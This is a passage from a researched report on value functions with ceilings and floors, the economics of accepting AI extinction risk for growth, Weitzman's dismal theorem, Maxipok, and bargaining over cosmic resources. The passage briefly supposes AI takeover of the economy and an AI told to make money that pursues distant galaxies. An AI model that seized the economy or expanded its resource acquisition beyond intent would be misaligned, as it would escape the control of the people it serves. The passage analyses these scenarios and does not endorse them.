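|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star system | 0.5 | −7 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^-22 |
| 10^12 star systems | 7 × 10^-13 | −7 × 10^9 | 1.4 × 10^-10 |
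| 10^21 star systems | 7 × 10^-22 | −6.9 | 13% |

With the highest ceiling, the 70–20–10 gamble is worth about 0.006, slightly more than extinction. But utopia is then worth almost nothing compared with the best future, which is the implication a ceiling was supposed to avoid. These results are linked because one bad star system subtracts roughly as much value as one good one adds, and 10^22 of them could go bad. Breaking the link would require a bad star system to count for almost nothing next to a utopia. For the break-even chance to be 1% while utopia stays at 0.5, each bad star system could subtract only about 10^-20.

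A deep but finite floor works better, though it brings back some of the problems with floors. Suppose the floor is at −D and the curve starts with the running example's slope, so D bad star systems take value halfway to the floor. The 70–20–10 gamble is then better than extinction only if D is less than 7. With a floor at −7, 70 bad star systems would bring value within 0.007 of it. Filling the rest of the accessible universe with misery would then subtract less than 0.007, about what a hundredth of a utopia adds under separate aggregation.

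If the chance of the worst future is one in a million, survival still has positive value with a floor as deep as −700,000. With that floor, further misery stops counting only once it fills several million star systems, which is still a tiny fraction of a galaxy. A floor deep enough to count the misery in enormous hells makes survival hard to justify unless those hells are extremely unlikely.

Logarithmic badness is probably the best compromise among these functions. Under it, a bigger hell is always worse, and survival has positive value if the chance of the best future is 70% and the chance of the worst is below about 1.9%. But it implies that an extra victim matters much less when there are many others, a view Parfit rejected.

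As Forethought points out, extinction might also leave our part of the universe to an alien civilisation that is more likely than we are to fill it with misery. Suppose there is a 50% chance that aliens would come and a 10% chance that they would then create the worst future. The chance of the worst future after human extinction is 5%, so survival is better if our own chance of creating it is clearly lower than that. Nobody knows the actual probabilities.

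However, the reply doesn't work if the ceiling is on the difference humanity makes. On such a view, preventing an alien hell is a benefit worth at most 1, while creating a hell ourselves is a loss without limit. A 5% chance of preventing the worst future is therefore worth at most 0.05, while even a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it is worth about −7 × 10^12. Forethought offers the reply in defense of views with a ceiling on the difference humanity makes, but the reply helps only views with a ceiling on the value of the universe.

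Another reply is that a ranking of futures doesn't settle what anyone may do, just as it doesn't with fanatical gambles. Mogensen notes that we may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which populations are better. This reply gives us good reason not to kill anyone, whatever the shape of the value function, but it helps less with choices that harm nobody. Suppose a donor is deciding whether to pay for a telescope that could detect dangerous asteroids. She would violate no one's rights by keeping the money, and on the view that caps good but not bad, the telescope makes the future worse in expectation. She can have other reasons to pay for it, such as protecting people alive today, but on that view she must still regard humanity's long-term survival as a regrettable side effect.

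### A St Petersburg game with losses

A ceiling on good gives the ordinary St Petersburg game a finite expected value, but the mirror-image game still has none. In that game, 2^n star systems fill with misery if the first heads comes on toss n. This outcome has probability 1/2^n and value −0.693 × 2^n, so each possible n adds −0.693 to the expected value, and the total falls without limit. With a floor that mirrors the ceiling, the mirror-image game is worth about −0.86.

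So a ceiling without a floor solves only half of the problem it was meant to solve. Any future with some chance of including the game has an expected value of minus infinity, so we can't use expected value to explain why a 1% risk of the game is better than a 50% risk. Christiano's contradiction also applies again. The logarithmic function gives this version of the game a finite value, but it doesn't do so for a version in which the losses grow fast enough.

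The finite size of the accessible universe removes the infinity, as it does for gains. If no loss can exceed 10^22 star systems, the game is worth about −51. A 2% chance of having to play would still outweigh a 98% chance of the best feasible future.

The view also remains fanatical about avoiding losses. It implies that a civilisation should create nine star systems of misery for certain if this would remove a one-in-10^21 chance of the worst future, because the certain misery has a value of −6.2 and the risk has a value of −6.9. A linear view gives the same ranking.

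### Pettigrew's argument from risk aversion

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, reaches a similar verdict without putting a ceiling on value. His example includes a best and a worst possible future. In both, ten billion people are alive at any time for a billion years. Nearly all of them live in extraordinary pleasure in the best future and in unremitting pain in the worst. If one year of such pleasure counts as 1, the two futures are worth 10^19 and −10^19. Pettigrew assigns a probability of one in 100,000 to the best future, one in ten million to the worst, and 1% to extinction within a century. Otherwise, the future is mediocre.

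On expected value, the happy future matters 100 times as much as the miserable one, so survival is good. Pettigrew instead uses Buchak's theory, which can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. He raises the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome to a power, such as 1.6, which represents moderate risk aversion. Someone with this attitude would rather create 35 happy lives for certain than take a 50% chance of creating 100.

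The happy future's chance of 10^-5 then gets a weight of 10^-8. The miserable future gets a weight of 1 − (1 − 10^-7)^1.6, or about 1.6 × 10^-7, so it matters 16 times as much as the happy one. Since survival makes both more likely, under this weighting donating to a charity that slightly raises the chance of a painless extinction ranks above doing nothing, which ranks above donating to one that slightly lowers it.

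This result depends on the odds, which barely affect the verdict of the ceiling-without-floor view. If the miserable future were a million times less likely than the happy one, instead of 100 times, its weight would be about 1.6 × 10^-11, and survival would be better. On the ceiling-without-floor view, a future with a one-in-10^11 chance of being the worst would still be terrible, with an expected value of around −7 × 10^10.

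Pettigrew also has to explain why morality should be averse to risk. He argues that we should combine the attitudes to risk of everyone a choice affects, giving more weight to the cautious. But most of these people don't exist yet, and which of them will exist depends on the choice, so it is unclear whose attitudes we should combine. Pettigrew doesn't take a position on what to conclude. He presents the argument as a challenge to people who prioritize the long-term future, and expects many to see it as a reason to reject the argument's moral assumptions.

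An earlier draft, Pettigrew's *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), gives an example in which work meant to secure a happy future can also make a miserable one more likely. Virologists sometimes engineer more dangerous viruses so that they can prepare treatments and vaccines, and someone could use the results to hold whole societies to ransom. Pettigrew also notes that if people can experience a wider range of misery than of pleasure, even ordinary expected value might favour extinction. With the odds above, that would require the miserable future to be more than 100 times as bad as the happy one is good. On the ceiling-without-floor function, the worst feasible future is about 7 × 10^21 times as bad as the best is good, so no aversion to risk is needed to favour extinction.

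## The same shapes in economic models of growth and catastrophe

Economists have long used a curve with a ceiling on good and no floor under bad, but they apply it to one person's consumption, not to whole futures. With it they ask how much risk of catastrophe is worth running for faster growth, and how much society should pay to avoid a disaster. The usual formula, constant-relative-risk-aversion utility, gives the wellbeing of a person who consumes an amount c each year as

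u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

When γ is 1, this formula would divide by zero, so economists use ū + log c instead, where log is the natural logarithm. The number γ is the person's relative risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. If consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1 and a quarter as much when γ is 2. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, which has a value of 0.

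If γ is above 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative and approaches zero as consumption grows, so utility stays below ū. Utility also falls without limit as consumption nears zero. Logarithmic utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor. If γ is below 1, utility has a floor but no ceiling.

All of this, like Bernoulli's point about money, concerns how much each person consumes, not how many people there are. An economist can therefore accept it and still think that value is linear in the number of lives.

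### A worked example

The numbers in this example are this report's own. Today's consumption is c = 1, life at that level is worth 6, and extinction is worth 0. Marginal utility, the value per unit of a small increase in consumption, is 1 at c = 1 on every curve. So ū is 6 for logarithmic utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

Suppose a new technology would multiply everyone's consumption by ten but has a probability r of killing everyone. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − r) × u(10) is more than 6, the utility of current consumption.

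| | Logarithmic | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility at ten times today's consumption | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| Utility at unlimited consumption | no limit | 7 | 6.5 |
| Highest acceptable risk for a tenfold rise | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption | anything short of certainty | 14% | 7.7% |
| Utility at a hundredth of today's consumption | 1.4 | −93 | −4,993.5 |

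When γ is 2, people today have six sevenths of the wellbeing that consumption could ever give them. Unlimited wealth can add only the last seventh, and a tenfold rise in consumption provides nine tenths of that seventh, which is why the two limits are so close.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses these curves to ask when society should keep using AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the simpler of his two models, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. (Jones admits that his risk figures are "completely made up".) Another year is worth it as long as

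δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a typical value for a year of life is about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6 today. With growth at 10% and risk at 1%, society should carry on until v reaches 10.

On the logarithmic curve, v is 6 + log c, so it reaches the stopping point of 10 when consumption has risen 55-fold. This takes 40 years, by which time the chance that humanity has died out is about a third. When γ is 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. Society should therefore stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. When γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

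But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the growth is worth it only while v is below 5. Since v is already 6, society should stop immediately, whichever of the three curves is right. Both risk levels are made up, and the shape of the curve matters a great deal at 1% but not at all at 2%.

Poorer people should be more willing to accept risk for growth. When γ is 2, a person with half the average American's consumption has a v of only 2.5. For that person, 10% growth would be worth even a 2% yearly risk, though it isn't for the average American.

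In the second model, the extinction risk comes all at once, when society adopts the technology. If humanity survives, consumption either grows by 10% a year instead of 2% or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. He also considers the case where AI halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each case.

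| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, the 7.1% for infinite consumption is half the 14% in the worked example. The technology adds less because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually have brought people close to the same ceiling without it.

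The ceiling applies to how good each year of life can be, so it doesn't limit the value of living more years. Fewer deaths also mean a larger population at every later date, and Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive. At his discount rate, halving the death rate raises total welfare by a third even if nobody gets any richer, which is enough by itself to justify a 25% risk of extinction. Most of the 29% in the table therefore comes from the extra years of life.

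The contrast grows when the future is discounted less. In another of Jones's calculations, with γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because the future that could be lost counts for more. If lives get longer, it rises to 91.2%.

Many people would find that last figure outrageous, and Jones mentions one reason. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk.

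### Later models

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much lower limits than Jones. They suppose that AI takes over the economy and either kills everyone immediately or raises growth to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable risk is 45% on the logarithmic curve, 0.28% when γ is 1.5 and about 0.001% when γ is 2. (One passage in the April 2026 version gives 0.0028% for the middle case, but the table behind it gives 0.28%.)

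The curves have the same shape as Jones's, so the difference must come from how the level of utility is set. Jones chose ū to match what Americans seem willing to pay for a year of life, while Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which puts them at 99.5% of the ceiling when γ is 1.5. A year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, or over $17 million at Jones's figure for American consumption. That is hard to reconcile with how people behave, so Jones's method seems better. The comparison also shows that we can conclude very little from γ until we know how close to the ceiling people already are.

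In another of their scenarios, extinction is certain but comes later. A planner with logarithmic utility would accept it in exchange for 30% growth if it came at least 42 years after the takeover. When γ is 1.5, the delay would have to be at least 196 years. The planner accepts these terms in large part because of the discount rate. At 3% a year, wellbeing 196 years from now counts for less than a three-hundredth as much as wellbeing today.

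Estimates of γ come from individuals, and Growiec and Prettner warn that a person's willingness to let consumption vary over time may not tell us how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Individual deaths also differ from extinction because survivors can have children.

Economists have used the same framework to ask how much to spend on safety. In Growiec and Prettner's model, even a planner with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. His conclusion is more robust because it doesn't depend on any view about the value of the long-term future.

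Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which stagnation carries no risk. If some dangerous technology already exists, further progress can reduce the total risk by providing solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to want to spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high.

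The ceiling on value that makes people wary of gambling for riches also makes them more willing to pay for safety as they get richer. When γ is 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 years of consumption to 13. The objection that standing still is also risky is a fair one against Jones's limits, though how much it changes them depends on the danger we already face. In the worked example, if turning down the gamble left a 5% risk of extinction from other causes, the highest acceptable risk for a tenfold rise in consumption would go from 13% to 17%.

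### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The results of these AI models depend mostly on the ceiling on value. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) studies the other end of the curve, where consumption nears zero. He proves what he calls the dismal theorem, which implies that extremely unlikely disasters can dominate any comparison of costs and benefits.

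The model has two periods, the present and roughly two centuries from now. Future consumption, after subtracting the damage from climate change, is uncertain. In the simplest version, its logarithm follows a bell curve whose spread is unknown. People have to estimate the spread from a finite number of observations, and they start with no firm upper limit on how large it could be.

If people knew the spread of possible changes in log consumption, terrible outcomes would be so improbable that the expected loss would be finite. Uncertainty about the spread gives the distribution a fat tail, where the probability of a drop falls only as some power of the drop's size.

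If the power is ten, a fall to a hundred-millionth of today's consumption is about a thousand times less likely than a fall to a ten-thousandth, because it is twice as large on the logarithmic scale and 2^10 is 1,024. But when γ is 2, it is 10,000 times as bad. Doubling the fall again on that scale makes it another thousand times less likely and 100 million times as bad. More observations raise the power, but at any power the losses eventually grow faster than the probabilities shrink.

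Strictly, the theorem is about expected marginal utility, which determines how much consumption people should give up now for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. That amount has no finite limit for any curve whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number, including the logarithm and even the square root of consumption, which never falls below zero. With this distribution, the expected loss is infinite when γ is above 1, but finite for the logarithm and the square root.

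Weitzman thinks climate change could be a case like this. He draws on 22 published studies and allows for warming that releases more greenhouse gases. He estimates a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He calls these estimates "wildly uncertain", and that uncertainty is part of his argument, because a less certain estimate has a fatter tail.

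#### What happens with a floor

Weitzman removes the infinity by putting a lower limit on consumption. A person who falls below it dies, and death has a utility of 0. He sets the limit using the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade consumption against small risks of death. When γ is 2 and a life is worth λ times present consumption, the limit is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption. For one person, Weitzman suggests a λ of about 100, which gives a limit of about a hundredth. For civilisation as a whole, λ could be far higher.

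The expected values are now finite, but they depend heavily on λ. Marginal utility at the limit is about 10,000 times its present level if λ is 100, and about a million times its present level if λ is 1,000. A one-in-10,000 chance of consumption falling to that limit would then add about 1 to expected marginal utility in the first case and about 100 in the second, compared with 1 for a future in which consumption stays the same. A trustworthy answer would therefore require knowing what civilisation is worth.

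#### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to both the utility curve and the tail of the probability distribution. If γ is above 1 and nothing limits how low consumption can fall, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would reduce consumption to zero, even if its chance of hitting Earth were one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus calls this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. This objection seems decisive against the unlimited version of the theorem, but it has less force against the version with a high λ, which Weitzman considers the important one.

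Nordhaus argues that scientists can put an upper limit on warming. Using 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core, he estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. He also criticises the way Weitzman combined the 22 studies. Weitzman averaged their upper estimates, but pooling independent evidence should give a narrower distribution than most of the individual studies do. Weitzman anticipated the argument for an upper limit in his original paper, and replied that nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do. A limit on warming makes the loss finite only if consumption at 12°C can't be arbitrarily close to zero.

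Nordhaus also looked at how often economies collapse, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its starting level is proportional to c^a, the tail is fatter when a is smaller. He estimated a at about 4.2 for ten-year declines in output of more than 15%, and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. With a at 3, he says, the theorem would apply only if γ were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

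That is the right condition for an infinite expected loss, but infinite expected marginal utility requires only that γ be at least a. The threshold for the worst collapses is therefore about 2.4, uncomfortably close to the 2 that Weitzman considers plausible. National collapses are also weak evidence about global consumption falling to almost nothing, because even the worst-hit countries had neighbours to trade with and flee to.

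Perhaps Nordhaus's most useful point is that the theorem doesn't include policies, so we can't infer from an infinite expected loss what to do about it. If no available policy could stop the largest asteroids, they don't affect which policy is best, however much they lower the expected value of the future.

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technicalities. Nordhaus also accepts much of the basic idea, agreeing that analysts must take extreme events seriously. The remaining dispute is whether those events alone determine the conclusion in the case of climate change.

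### From consumption to whole futures

The mechanism behind the dismal theorem applies to any value function without a floor, as in the St Petersburg game with losses. Weitzman's problem with λ also carries over, because if the value of whole futures has a floor, the judgment about survival depends on how low that floor is.

But losses are unlimited for different reasons in the two cases. In Weitzman's model, the curve becomes infinitely steep as consumption nears zero. On a view of whole futures with a ceiling but no floor, there can always be more victims, each of whom suffers a finite amount. Limiting how bad one life can be would therefore limit the losses in Weitzman's model, but not on the view without a floor. In the version of the model with a minimum level of consumption, the worst outcome is death, which has a utility of 0. No future in that version is worse than extinction, so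 it leaves out the futures that make survival look bad on a view without a floor.

The popularity of these curves among economists also isn't evidence that badness has no floor. With Jones's figures and a γ of 2, a life becomes worse than death when consumption falls below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. With a γ of 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than that, and it would be absurd to conclude that they would be better off dead. The formula may adequately describe how Americans weigh money against small risks of death, but it is not a theory of how bad a life can be.

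Jones's planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive. With γ at 2, there is a ceiling on what wealth can do for each person, but total welfare still rises in proportion to population for a given level of consumption per person. If the technology left everyone's consumption unchanged but immediately made the population a million times larger, total welfare would be a million times higher. The planner would accept a 99.9998% risk of extinction for this, despite refusing a 15% risk for unlimited wealth.

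## Survival, shared resources and bargaining

Jones's planner has to weigh the risk of extinction against how good life would be for the survivors. If the value of whole futures has a low ceiling, survival may be nearly all that matters. On the ceiling-and-floor function from the running example, ten star systems of good have a value of 0.999, so a civilisation that survives and spreads even slightly has almost nothing left to gain.

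The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule, Maxipok, that fits this picture. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe, such as extinction or permanent tyranny. MacAskill and Assadi argue against Maxipok in a 2026 Forethought paper.

### Two ways to improve the future

Let P be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. These are the figures if someone wastes the time or money under their control. If they act instead, the figures become P′ and K′. With catastrophe valued at 0, the action improves expected value by

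P′K′ − PK = (P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K).

MacAskill and Assadi call (P′ − P)K the action's existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. They call P′(K′ − K) its trajectory impact, because it comes from changing how good the future is if humanity avoids catastrophe.

In their main example, Strong World Government, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A world government would remove that risk, but it would also reduce diversity and lock in authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If K is 1, the government's existential impact is 0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05, so forming it lowers expected value by 0.04, but following Maxipok would still mean forming it.

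The example stipulates a 5% loss of value. Suppose instead that the government would reduce the amount of good civilisation produces, measured in star systems, by 5%. On a linear view, this changes nothing. With the running example's ceiling, whether the government is worth having depends on how large the civilisation would otherwise be. If it would be one common-sense utopia, the government is still a mistake, with an expected value of 0.482 with it and 0.495 without it. If it would fill ten star systems, the government is better, with an expected value of 0.9986 with it and 0.989 without it. Above about four star systems, the government is the better choice and Maxipok gives the right answer.

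### Do futures fall into two clusters?

Maxipok would be safe in general if futures were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. MacAskill and Assadi call the claim that they are Dichotomy. In their precise version, the difference humanity makes to the value of the universe is very likely to be either close to zero or close to some high value, and no action can move it into the gap between them. If the differences near each of these two values are small, trajectory impact is always small. An action that achieves, say, 90% of the best possible overall impact must then achieve nearly as large a share of the best possible existential impact.

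A low upper bound on value is one reason to believe Dichotomy, and the extremity of the best is another. Bostrom suggested a third: sufficiently good civilisations might all drift towards the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so that they can't change his mind. This example seems enough to show that survival doesn't guarantee a good future, although it leaves open how often survival would lead to one.

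The argument from a ceiling works only if the ceiling is low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, but high enough that we aren't near it already, since otherwise survival would add little. Even the running example's ceiling is a little too high for small futures. A civilisation confined to the solar system scores 0.5 if it becomes a common-sense utopia and 0.29 if it achieves half as much good, and neither score falls in a cluster at the top or the bottom.

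If there is no floor, Dichotomy fails for a different reason. Catastrophes then range in value from 0, for extinction, to about −7 × 10^21, for the worst feasible future on the running example's function. The formula above counts every catastrophe as 0, so it leaves out the value of making a terrible future less terrible, which may be the most valuable thing anyone could do on such a view. Survival may also be bad in expectation, in which case following Maxipok would make the expected outcome worse.

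A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objected that Bostrom had offered a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. The commenter also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, that most of the ways humanity could get stuck with a worse future might lose more than 90% of the value and so count as existential catastrophes themselves. This is more reasonable than the original, and Strong World Government doesn't refute it, because the claim allows exceptions. The more serious problem is that humanity might divide up the universe, which would make middling futures common.

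### When groups divide the resources

Different groups could settle different parts of space. Forethought thinks star systems may be easier to defend than to attack because they are so far apart, so the first division of territory could last indefinitely. The table applies the value functions from the running example to three such divisions of the accessible universe. In the table, joint aggregation has a floor that mirrors the ceiling.

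| How groups use the resources | Linear | Joint | Separate, with a floor | Separate, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% good, 70% worthless | 0.3 | just under 1 | just under 1 | just under 1 |
| 30% good, 69% worthless, 1% bad | 0.29 | just under 1 | about 0 | −7 × 10^19 |
| 1% good, 97% worthless, 2% bad | −0.01 | about −1 | about 0 | −1.4 × 10^20 |

On the linear view, value rises with the share of resources put to good uses, so it can fall anywhere between the extremes. Giving better values slightly more influence before the division would make the future slightly better without reducing existential risk. If value has a ceiling, a small share for good uses is enough to get close to it, as long as nobody produces bads. MacAskill and Assadi include this condition, and conclude that dividing the resources counts against Dichotomy on bounded views too.

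Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought that dividing resources could support Dichotomy if there were a vast number of groups, because good and bad territories would average out. Suppose 10,000 groups each have an independent 10% chance of putting their territory to the best use, and otherwise waste it. On a linear view, the total value will almost certainly be between 9% and 11% of the maximum, so surviving futures do cluster. But people could still shift the cluster, which Dichotomy says no action can do. Raising each group's chance from 10% to 11% would increase the value of survival by a tenth, the same gain in expected value as raising the probability of survival from 80% to 88%.

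### Trading galaxies

Groups that divide the universe can also trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, examines whether trade could produce a mostly-great future even if only a minority has the right values. In one example of what philosophers call moral trade, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

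In the essay's large-scale example, most people have a bounded value function and believe that a common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value. A smaller group is total utilitarian, with a linear value function. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and gets nearly everything it could want, while the utilitarians take every other accessible galaxy. The utilitarians give up one galaxy in 20 billion, so even if they started with a claim to only 1% of the universe, the fraction of possible value they achieve, by their own standard, rises from 0.01 to almost 1.

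The majority's gain is less obvious. Suppose that each side securely owns half of all star systems and doesn't care which ones. The majority's score is already just under 1, but each extra system still raises it by a tiny amount, so the majority would not give any away for nothing. The utilitarians have only star systems to offer, so no trade can benefit both sides. A bargain is therefore possible only if the two groups differ about something besides how easily they are satisfied, such as where their resources are, when they get them or how much risk they accept.

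Location plays that role in the essay's example, because people who love Earth would happily trade distant galaxies for full control of nearby ones. Risk could do the same, since a ceiling makes people cautious about gains. Suppose each group owns one nearby star system and a claim to two distant ones, with a 40% chance that aliens have already settled the distant pair. The group with the running example's ceiling values its holdings at 0.725. If it swaps its claim for the linear group's nearby system, it has two safe systems, which it values at 0.75. The swap also raises the linear group's expected holdings from 2.2 systems to 2.4.

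The terms of a deal also depend on what would happen without one. A common way to predict them is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. If the alternative is a secure equal split, as above, each side keeps its half. If the alternative is instead a winner-take-all war that each side has an even chance of winning, both expect a score of 0.5 without a deal. With the running example's value functions, the bounded group then gets about 73 star systems and the linear group gets the rest of the accessible universe, and each scores just under 1. The bounded group ends up with less than one part in 10^20 of the resources because further systems add almost nothing to its score, while every system adds equally to the linear group's.

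#### Satiable people and insatiable ones

The timing of bargaining matters because most people have several kinds of desire. Economists describe some of these combinations with quasilinear utility, in which the benefit from one kind of good levels off, as it usually does for personal comfort, while the benefit from another keeps growing in proportion to the amount. According to Forethought, if bargaining happened now, many people could get most of what they want from goods whose benefit levels off. Once they were very rich, they would already have these goods, and only the desires that are hard to satisfy would be left to bargain over.

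Some philosophers hope those remaining desires would be altruistic, but a person could also want to live as long as possible, collect galaxies or build ever more shrines to a god. One person's wish to be the richest alive can be fully satisfied, but if many people have that wish, there is no limit to what they collectively want. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could earn $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. This is weak evidence about people who might be millions of times richer than we are, but it gives little support to the idea that wealth alone makes people generous.

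### Why linear views gain little from each other

Suppose two groups have linear views, and each thinks the other's best use of resources is worthless. Every star system one group gains is one the other loses, and each group cares just as much about losing a system whether it owns ten or ten billion. The best they can do is divide the universe in some proportion, and trade doesn't improve on that division.

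They can do better only if some use of resources appeals to both. Forethought calls this a hybrid good, and suggests that people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create beings who are both blissful and wise. If a hybrid is worth 60% as much as the best use on each view, both groups should convert equal amounts of their territory to it. For every two star systems converted, one from each group, each group gives up one system's worth of value and gets 1.2. But if the hybrid is worth less than 50% on both views, each group does better alone. People with linear views probably have very particular ideas about the best use of resources, so most hybrids would be worth far less than 50% to them.

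People with similar views may have the least to trade. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both think worship is supremely important but disagree about which god deserves it, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob could each probably strike a better bargain with Claudia than with each other, because no act of worship can honour both gods.

People with different linear views have more to bargain over if one regards the other's ideal world as bad. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, gives an example from population ethics. A total utilitarian might think a critical-level theorist's ideal world achieves about 1% of the possible value. The utilitarian's ideal world might be full of people whose welfare is below the critical level, so the critical-level theorist would consider it worse than nothing.

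Suppose the theorist and the utilitarian each control half the universe, and she considers a star system arranged to his ideal 40% as bad as one arranged to hers is good. The theorist then scores 0.3 and the utilitarian about 0.505. Suppose also that he could raise everyone to the critical level by giving up 10% of the value he gets from each system. If she gave him 15% of the universe in return, she would score 0.35 and he would score about 0.59. Both gain, but she is giving up resources to stop him from doing something she thinks is bad. If people expect such deals, some may plan worse things than they otherwise would.

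Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic, and people with linear preferences shared the distant galaxies equally, altruists would get about 1%, and those with the right values would get less. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain that the hope of trade is a good reason to think the future is worth more than 1% of what it could be. MacAskill's own estimate, given survival, is 5–10%, but this excludes the risk of futures with vast amounts of suffering.

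### Stratified utopia

Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* extends the Milky Way bargain to the whole universe. People have mundane values, such as raising children and going to parties, that saturate at a human scale and concern things near Earth. They also have exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, that scale with resources and don't depend on location. Nardo imagines space divided into shells around Earth. The innermost is much like our world without its atrocities, the next few have better institutions and longer lives, and the outermost contain whatever produces the most value, however strange. If 1% of the universe went to mundane values and 99% to exotic values, each might be 99% satisfied.

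A footnote in the essay gives an example in which mundane values give a weight of 100 to nearby resources and 1 to distant ones, and exotic values have the opposite weights. If both kinds of resource are split equally, each side scores 50.5. If the mundane side gets everything nearby and the exotic side gets everything distant, which is the Nash solution, each scores 100. Neither side's value has a ceiling in this example, so even linear views can gain a lot from trade if they want different resources.

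Nardo puts the probability of a stratified utopia at only about 5%. This comes from multiplying the probabilities of four premises:

- Resources go to the values that care about them most (75%).
- Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens (50%).
- They still want different resources at that time (45%).
- The division lasts (30%).

The third premise is doubtful because people with mundane values might end up seeking distant resources. Someone who doesn't care about distant galaxies could tell a powerful AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI would then pursue those galaxies. People could also compete for status by owning more of space than their neighbours. Nardo replies that status depends more on price than on size, and that nearby resources would be scarcer and so more expensive. That may be right, but it would mean more competition for the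 places that people with mundane values want to protect.

Nardo also worries that aliens might leave humanity with too few resources for mundane values. The essay cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which humanity would control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 100,000 average galaxies contain about 5 × 10^16 stars, so sharing the universe shouldn't trouble anyone content with a common-sense utopia, though people with linear views would lose out.

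One commenter thought Nardo had started with an appealing future and then looked for arguments that it would happen, and Nardo accepted the criticism as fair. The same commenter expected a war over values to end with one winner taking everything. The bargaining example above shows why both sides should want to avoid such a war, but people have often fought wars they had good reason to avoid.

The commenter's strongest objection was that some people's utopias are bad for others. One person might consider wild nature full of suffering, and another might consider a world managed by AI a kind of torture. Nardo answered that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about scale, so they would mind much more about distant galaxies than about Earth. This reply works for someone with a linear view, but not for someone who aggregates goods and bads separately under a low ceiling. If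 wild nature on Earth adds up to even one star system's worth of bad, that person loses half of all possible value, and nothing in the other galaxies can restore it. Nardo also conceded that people with mundane values can want incompatible things. Some would mourn if the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem were never rebuilt, and others if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

### Threats

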